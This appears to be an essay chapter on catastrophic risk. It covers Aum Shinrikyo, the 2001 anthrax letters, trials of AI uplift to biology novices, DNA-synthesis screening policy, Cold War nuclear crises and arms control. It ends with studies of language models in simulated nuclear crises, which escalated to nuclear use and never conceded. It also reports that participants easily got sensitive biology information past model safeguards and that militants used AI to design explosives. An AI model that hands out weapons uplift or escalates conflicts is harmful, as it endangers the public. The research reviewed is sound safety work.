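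Aum began as a yoga studio opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s by Chizuo Matsumoto, an acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. The nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

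Some of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons projects were fantasies. Members searched Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. The biological programme was more serious. Its head had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult made large quantities of what it hoped were two deadly agents and sprayed them around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

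*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what went wrong, with help from cult members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism. It had avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because the police could have traced a purchase. Even with the right strain, the cult would probably have failed at a later stage. It had money and educated staff, but they had little practical experience with bacteria, and Asahara's whims often decided what they worked on. Asahara himself concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

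The cult's failure owed little to the police. When neighbours of one of its buildings complained about a foul smell during a release, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

By then the cult had turned to chemical weapons, with more success. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the toll as 13 dead and thousands injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, is now about 1.2 billion people. Sarin does not spread from person to person, so no private group could kill close to that many people with it, though one might with a contagious disease.

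### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

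If the FBI was right, one employee with the right training and access to a laboratory carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which a cult with millions of dollars had failed to do. He may not have wanted to kill many people, since the letters to news organisations told the reader to take penicillin and those to the senators named the disease. Anthrax, like sarin, does not spread from person to person.

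### Ability times motive

These two cases fit an old explanation of why private mass killing is so rare. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that new technologies would put the ability within reach of individuals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose, all of which people who want to kill strangers at random usually lack. People with both ability and motive, such as Ivins or the mathematician and letter-bomber Theodore Kaczynski, become famous because they are so unusual. Amodei fears that an AI model could guide an angry person of average ability through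 work that now takes an expert, much as technical support guides people through computer problems.

The simplest version of the arithmetic is

expected attackers = *N* × *f*

where *N* is the number of people able to carry out an attack and *f* is the fraction of them willing to. Suppose that ten thousand people are able and one in a million is willing. The expected number of attackers is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01, so there is about a 1 per cent chance that even one exists. If ten million people become able and the fraction stays the same, the expected number is 10. The danger has grown a thousandfold, and the chance that there is at least one attacker is now above 99.99 per cent. With a contagious disease, one may be enough.

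Bostrom reasons the same way about his "apocalyptic residual". However cruel or self-defeating an act is, some people in a large enough population will want to commit it, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity.

But there is no good reason to expect *f* to stay the same. If Amodei is right about the correlation, today's experts are unusually peaceful and the newcomers would be more dangerous. If the newcomers were ten times as willing, the expected number of attackers would be 100, and the danger would grow ten-thousandfold. The fraction could also rise over time, since Bostrom expects a first attack to give other people the idea.

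The share of capable people who would attempt an attack could just as easily fall. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, though he has rarely seen it made, is that people who could use such a weapon may not want to. A disease may infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent men. The work might also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. If only one newcomer in a hundred million were both willing and persistent enough, the expected number of attackers among ten million newcomers would be 0.1, which is ten times the original danger instead of a thousand times. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he doesn't want to rely on murderers being impatient, and he notes that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were patient.

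History is little help in choosing between these numbers. Suppose that ten thousand people had the necessary skill throughout the past fifty years and that one of them, the sender of the anthrax letters, used it to kill. That is one attack for every 500,000 person-years, so ten million people would produce 20 attacks a year. But this estimate is extremely uncertain because it rests on a single event, and its 95 per cent range runs from one attack every two years to about 110 a year. The anthrax letters may also be a poor guide to how many people would start a pandemic. The multiplication gives a reason to worry about wider access, but nobody knows *f* well enough to turn it into a forecast.

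### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

*N* is easier to study, because researchers can give untrained people an AI model and harmless tasks, then compare their results with those of people who have only the internet.

A small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 found no evidence that Claude helped people with basic procedures, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In a later test, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had newer versions of Claude, without the usual safeguards, scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those who had only the internet, though writing a better plan doesn't show that someone could make a weapon. Amodei says the company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success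 in several relevant areas. Anthropic responded by adding filters that block dangerous answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks, without human help, on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, such as measuring small amounts of liquid and keeping cells alive. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

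Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, although this could also be chance. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

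This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against a very large effect, at least from the models of mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

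*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study with no laboratory work, found a much larger effect. The researchers gave difficult biology problems to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and to 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds. The ten alternated between having AI and having only the internet, while each of the 47 worked under one condition throughout. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets, without AI and with only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better still when they worked alone. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

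The gap between the two studies may be only partly due to AI's inability to supply practical skill along with answers. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the Cambridge participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that some failures that had looked like clumsiness at the bench started with wrong advice from the AI, and that models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. This suggests that a new trial might find a larger effect, but nobody has shown this in a laboratory.

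Even a perfect trial of this kind would test only part of an attack. The Cambridge participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and no reason to hide, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory and buy the materials in secret, avoid infecting himself, and then spread the disease. But he might have years instead of eight weeks, several helpers and a better model. Small gains could also multiply over a long project, since a factor of 1.4 at each of five stages comes to more than 5. The trial showed no sign of this. The estimated gain for finishing all three core tasks was only about 1.3.

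### Whether practical skill still protects us

Sceptics can make a good case that practical skill and organisation are still the main barrier. Much of what biologists know is tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing and watching and cannot easily write down. Aum had scientists, buildings, money and years, and still failed. About 94 per cent of the novices in Cambridge could not finish the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. A group large enough to divide the work also has to keep it secret, pay for it and stop members from leaving. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had ever started a biological weapons project or made a dangerous organism by itself.

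Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest kinds of misuse take only basic laboratory skills, so it is unwise to rely on inexperience for security. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent such attacks, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The Cambridge trial partly supports them. Growing cells was supposed to be delicate work that people have to learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it. Also, although six per cent of the trial's 153 participants is only a few people, the same share of a million would be 60,000.

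Aum may also be a poor guide to future attempts. Bleek thinks it failed as much because of bungling as because the work was inherently difficult, and that a later group might be more competent. University of Cambridge research described in the Irish Times found that militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had already used several AI models for tasks that included designing explosive devices.

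Both sides of this argument concentrate on novices, although the anthrax letters probably came from an expert. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Scientists like these already have the tacit knowledge, but an AI model might save them months of work or do the work of colleagues they lack. None of these trials measures how much AI would help them.

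The evidence supports the sceptics about the 2025 models, but later models are largely untested. A safeguard that works regardless of what an attacker knows would therefore be valuable. The most developed candidate is controlling an ingredient that both novices and experts would need.

### Checking who buys DNA

Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA from companies that make them to a given sequence. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks the customer's identity and that they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, a member of staff investigates and may refuse the order or report it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen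 depends on it. Screening these orders is also far less intrusive than monitoring whole populations.

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s. Leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common standards, and the US government issued non-binding guidance in 2010.

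A test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public in 2024 showed how little this had achieved. Under FBI oversight, they placed disguised orders for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Of 38 providers, 36 filled the order. The DC Journal reports that these included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test, so 24 of the 25 other firms must have shipped too, and membership made almost no difference. The test covered screening as companies practised it in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, and some may have improved since. Receiving the DNA is also not the same as having a working virus. But the test showed that some firms did not screen and others screened badly, and a law that merely required screening would solve only the first problem.

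The first is a collective action problem. Suppose screening adds $3 to the cost of an order. The firm that pays for it gets nothing in return, because its customers receive the same DNA either way and the benefit of preventing a pandemic goes to everybody on Earth. A rival that skips the check can charge $3 less and deliver sooner. AI companies face the same temptation. Amodei says the filters on some of Anthropic's models account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running them, and worries that competitors will save money by removing theirs.

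If an attacker knows which DNA firms don't screen, screening by the others offers almost no protection, because he needs only one careless seller. In this respect the firms are worse off than the islanders with their rubbish, since each load an islander clears does some good even if the others do nothing. Partial coverage can work if the attacker doesn't know which firms screen. Where 80 per cent of sellers screen well, someone who chooses blindly has a 20 per cent chance of getting one order through, and a 0.8 per cent chance of getting three through from sellers he picks independently. He also risks a police investigation. IFP estimates that about 80 per cent of providers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, and that the remaining gap is tolerable as long as it stays unclear which providers don't screen. Fear of being traced seems to have pushed Aum away from legitimate suppliers,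 so this kind of deterrence is plausible.

The world is probably well short of that figure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers, though some of the others may screen without disclosing it.

### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, 15 months after its own deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records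 for at least eight years and screen all but the shortest sequences with tools that a government agency has tested. The agency will also stage mock attacks on suppliers, which addresses the weakness that the MIT test exposed. Laboratories that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It also covers desktop machines that print DNA, which could otherwise let buyers bypass the suppliers. The machines will have to block any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. Bostrom had suggested going further and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, instead of letting anybody buy a machine.

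The big gap is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers can keep skipping the checks and undercutting its rivals. Certification may also make matters slightly worse, because laboratories need to know which suppliers qualify, and an attacker could use the same information to work out which do not.

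Congress could close the gap, and bills in both chambers would extend screening to private buyers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A firm that already pays for screening has good reason to want its competitors to pay too. It might also welcome rules that small newcomers find hard to afford, a danger that Mehta and Hopkins (2026) acknowledge in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

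Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in late October 2026 the government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will study how to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but it does not oblige any DNA company to screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a stronger law that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

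No treaty covers any of this. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even dictators don't want terrorists to start a pandemic. Mehta and Hopkins put more hope in trade. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to follow American rules to sell to them. China has no national screening policy, but its largest providers have joined the industry consortium and say that they screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a requirement covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, though an attacker could still use the providers that fill the other half.

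## The nuclear arms race and the control of crises

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and their leaders have a great deal to lose. Companies that screen DNA orders, by contrast, have to guard against a few dangerous customers among many harmless ones. The leaders who came closest to nuclear war did not want it, and the danger came from instability. Scarcity explains little of that instability, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had vast territories and their own oil and coal, and each feared the other's weapons most of all.

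### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. That month its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered the new United Nations a plan to abolish them, drawing on a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had helped to write. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police national atomic programmes, because the same mines, plants and reactors can serve power stations or bombs, and an inspector would have to prove what their owner intended. It proposed instead that an international authority own or manage everything dangerous. Any uranium enrichment plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

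Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-offer that kept the veto. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls.

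The two governments never settled three matters:

- **Inspection.** Secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's few advantages. Foreigners in its mines and factories would have seen how badly the war had weakened it, and where to aim.
- **Sanctions.** Most members of the UN then sided with the United States. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could have found itself facing punishment that its rivals had voted for.
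- **Timing.** Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

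Better diplomacy might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and abolition is unusually hard to verify because even a small hidden stockpile matters. Ten hidden warheads would give a state a monopoly if its rival had disarmed, but almost no advantage if each side already had 1,500.

### Why a government that wants peace might strike first

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have missiles that a surprise attack by the other could mostly destroy. Each can wait or strike. Each cell in the table below shows the result for A, then the result for B. Peace is worth 0 and total destruction is −100.

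| Vulnerable forces | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| **A strikes** | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

Neither government is aggressive. If A expects B to wait, A does best by waiting, because even a successful attack would bring it a loss of 20. But if A expects B to strike, striking reduces A's loss from 100 to 60. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B is about to strike. A's expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 20(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 20 + 40*p*, if it strikes. Striking is therefore better for A when *p* is above one third. B can make the same calculation, and A knows this, so each government's fear of a strike can increase the other's.

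Now suppose each side has enough weapons that would survive any attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines. Strategists call this a secure second-strike force.

| Secure forces | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **A strikes** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

A now loses 100 if it strikes, whatever B does, while its expected loss from waiting is still only 100*p*. Even a government that is 90 per cent sure an attack is coming does better to wait, and it loses nothing by checking whether a warning is false.

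Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe that both superpowers had reasonably secure forces by the mid-1960s, and that this made the rivalry more stable. Before then, American war plans favoured striking first in a crisis much more strongly. Some ways of protecting the weapons created new dangers. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but a side that built enough of them could threaten the other side's silos.

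The second table also leaves out smaller wars. If neither side will start a suicidal nuclear war over a border raid, border raids may become safer to start. India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis happened when the nuclear balance was still closer to the one in the first table. The United States could hit the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads, while only a few dozen missiles on Soviet soil could reach the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to narrow that gap and partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion.

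President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October from photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane. His military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. After nearly a week of secret debate, he chose a naval blockade instead.

Soviet and American records opened since the Cuban missile crisis show that Kennedy's advisers did not know how strong the Soviet force in Cuba was. American intelligence estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, but there were more than 40,000. The troops also had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invading army. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, did not learn this until 1992. Moscow had ordered the Soviet commander not to fire the weapons without permission, but he and his officers had physical control of them.

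The worst day was 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without asking Moscow. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia. In the Atlantic, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from heat and bad air. One officer later recalled that the captain, thinking war might have begun, ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him. Accounts differ about how close the captain came to firing.

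The two leaders, meanwhile, were looking for a way out of the crisis. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, but he did not order the attack. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would secretly remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months. The next morning Khrushchev announced that the Soviet missiles would be withdrawn from Cuba. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared to accept a public exchange of missiles through the United Nations if the private offer failed.

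### The false alarm of September 1983

By 1983 both sides had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, but the Soviet Union still relied heavily on missiles in silos and had built satellites to warn of an attack on those missiles. Relations were very bad. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to place new missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

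Just after midnight on 26 September, the satellites signalled the launch of an American missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he did not know this. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles and that the system was new and unreliable. Ground radars showed nothing, but it was too early for them to detect a missile. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

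Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and a few senior officials would have made that decision, with perhaps a quarter of an hour to do so. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations disputed the story that one man had saved the world, saying that Soviet commanders would have needed confirmation from several systems before retaliating. Much of the detail in the story comes from Petrov himself. Both accounts may be true, since he removed one danger and his superiors might still have caught the mistake if he had not.

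How much to trust a warning depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose the satellites always detect a real attack and wrongly report one on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, a warning has only a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when officers might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, the same warning has a 91 per cent chance of being real. If a country's forces are vulnerable, that is far above the one-third chance at which striking first becomes the better choice. A false alarm like Petrov's would therefore have been much more dangerous on 27 October 1962.

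### Luck or deterrence

Scholars still disagree about whether the world survived the Cold War through luck or because deterrence works. Those who credit luck point to the many dangerous events that leaders neither ordered nor knew about. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that safety measures caused some of these events. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear he mistook for an intruder and raised the alarm. This set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their nuclear-armed planes before an officer stopped them.

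Defenders of deterrence, such as Sagan's long-time opponent Kenneth Waltz, reply that fear of nuclear war made leaders careful. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions they had ruled out. Gavin similarly counts thermonuclear weapons among the reasons great powers stopped fighting wars of conquest. On this view, a false alarm that goes no further than the duty officer is evidence that the safeguards work.

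The two sides are partly explaining different things. Deterrence gives a leader a strong reason not to start a nuclear war, but it does less to stop a submarine captain who thinks the war has already started. Their main disagreement is about how many barriers to nuclear war remained when one failed. If B-59 had fired, Kennedy might have treated it as one captain's act and not escalated, or he might have attacked Cuba and faced a hundred nuclear weapons he had not known about. Historians cannot determine from the archives which he would have done, because B-59 did not fire.

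As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A yearly risk of 1 per cent comes to about 63 per cent over a century, and a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent comes to about 10 per cent. Modest improvements therefore matter a lot. Halving the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would cut the risk over a century from 63 per cent to 39 per cent.

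Nobody can measure the yearly risk of nuclear war. Two states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war between them. The chance of this is 46 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk. By the usual statistical standard, it rules out only a constant risk above about 4 per cent a year. Even this evidence may make the risk look too low, because a war that killed most people would leave few survivors to record it.

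Counting near misses doesn't solve the problem, because one would also have to know how likely each was to end in war. The risk also changes over time. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in October 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Even the lower figure is about the same as the total risk over 40 years at 1 per cent a year, and the crisis lasted less than two weeks. Possible nuclear wars also differ in size. Some would fall well short of Bostrom's threshold of devastation, while a war between the largest powers might far exceed it, mostly because of the famine that followed.

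### What the remedies changed

The Cuban crisis showed that Washington and Moscow communicated too slowly. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took hours to reach Kennedy, and by the next day the two leaders were announcing terms by radio because it was faster. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between the two capitals. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages give people time to think and are easier to translate accurately.

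In the first table, a believable message of reassurance lowers *p*. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, and the United States sent planes to investigate. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights to Moscow. But a government planning a surprise attack would also send reassuring messages, so the hotline works best when the other side can check the message. The hotline would also have been little use to Petrov, who had only minutes.

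The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was meant to limit the number of nuclear states. Five states that already had weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and nearly all others eventually promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are now nine. Nine states can form 36 pairs, compared with 300 for 25 states. Most of these pairs would not be enemies, but each new nuclear state adds more officers who might misread data from a warning system.

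The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and building a bomb is expensive. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared, which led to stronger inspection rules after 1991. The treaty has been less successful at disarmament than at limiting the spread of weapons. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when Bostrom puts it at 70,000, and it is now about 12,000.

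Limits on weapons began in 1972 and avoided the dispute over inspections that had defeated the Baruch Plan. The first agreement covered silos and submarines, which each side could count by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. A companion treaty restricted missile defences because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, and so make striking first look safe. Inspectors came later, under the 1987 treaty that abolished medium-range missiles, after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that secrecy was harming his country more than it helped.

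The type of weapon can matter more than the number of weapons. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker would need 200 missiles but has only 100. A treaty signed in 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect.

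### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. For the treaty's last three years, the two governments had few ways to check each other's compliance.

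Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman said it was hard to imagine an informal extension. The White House spokeswoman, asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the old terms, replied "Not to my knowledge", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*. The two countries' armed forces did agree to restore high-level contacts, which had lapsed in 2021.

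President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times. American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fakti.bg (*Reuters*, 2026). China's ambassador had ruled out joining negotiations with the United States and Russia. Russia wants any new deal to count British and French weapons. In mid-November the American ambassador to NATO still described a treaty among all the nuclear powers as possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

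Arms limits are harder to agree on among three rivals than between two, even when everyone acts in good faith. Two rivals can both be content with equal forces. But suppose each of three rivals wants as many warheads as the other two combined, in case they join against it. If their arsenals are *a*, *b* and *c*, then *a* = *b* + *c* and *b* = *a* + *c*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *a* = *a* + 2*c*, so *c* must be zero, and by the same reasoning so must *a* and *b*. All three can be satisfied only if none of them has any warheads, which brings back the problem of the ten hidden warheads.

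The end of the limits does not by itself return the world to the situation in the first table, because American and Russian submarines are still hard to find. The more likely harm is that each side will plan for the worst because it is no longer sure what the other has.

### Language models in simulated crises

Artificial intelligence could also give leaders less time to think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race in military AI might lead some governments, especially weaker ones that are losing ground, to hand over launch decisions to AI. It cites as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for ordering retaliation if the leadership had been killed. But such a system can also give leaders less reason to launch in a hurry, because they know that retaliation is assured.

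Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. AI may still shape what those humans read, so researchers have begun to test how language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic strike in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because random accidents in the game made a model's action more severe than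 the one it had chosen. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

The models could also have made any of eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but they never made one. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, ended the Cuban missile crisis by each conceding something.

One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but became aggressive and won three-quarters of the games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the change. The games also had rules for winning, and every game produced a winner, whereas the second table does not end with one.

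A smaller experiment suggests that such rules matter a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and each version was run only a few times, so League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's games was responsible for the different results.

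In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) put more weight on the models' training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use their weapons. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie add that these games provide evidence about language models but little about how human leaders would behave.

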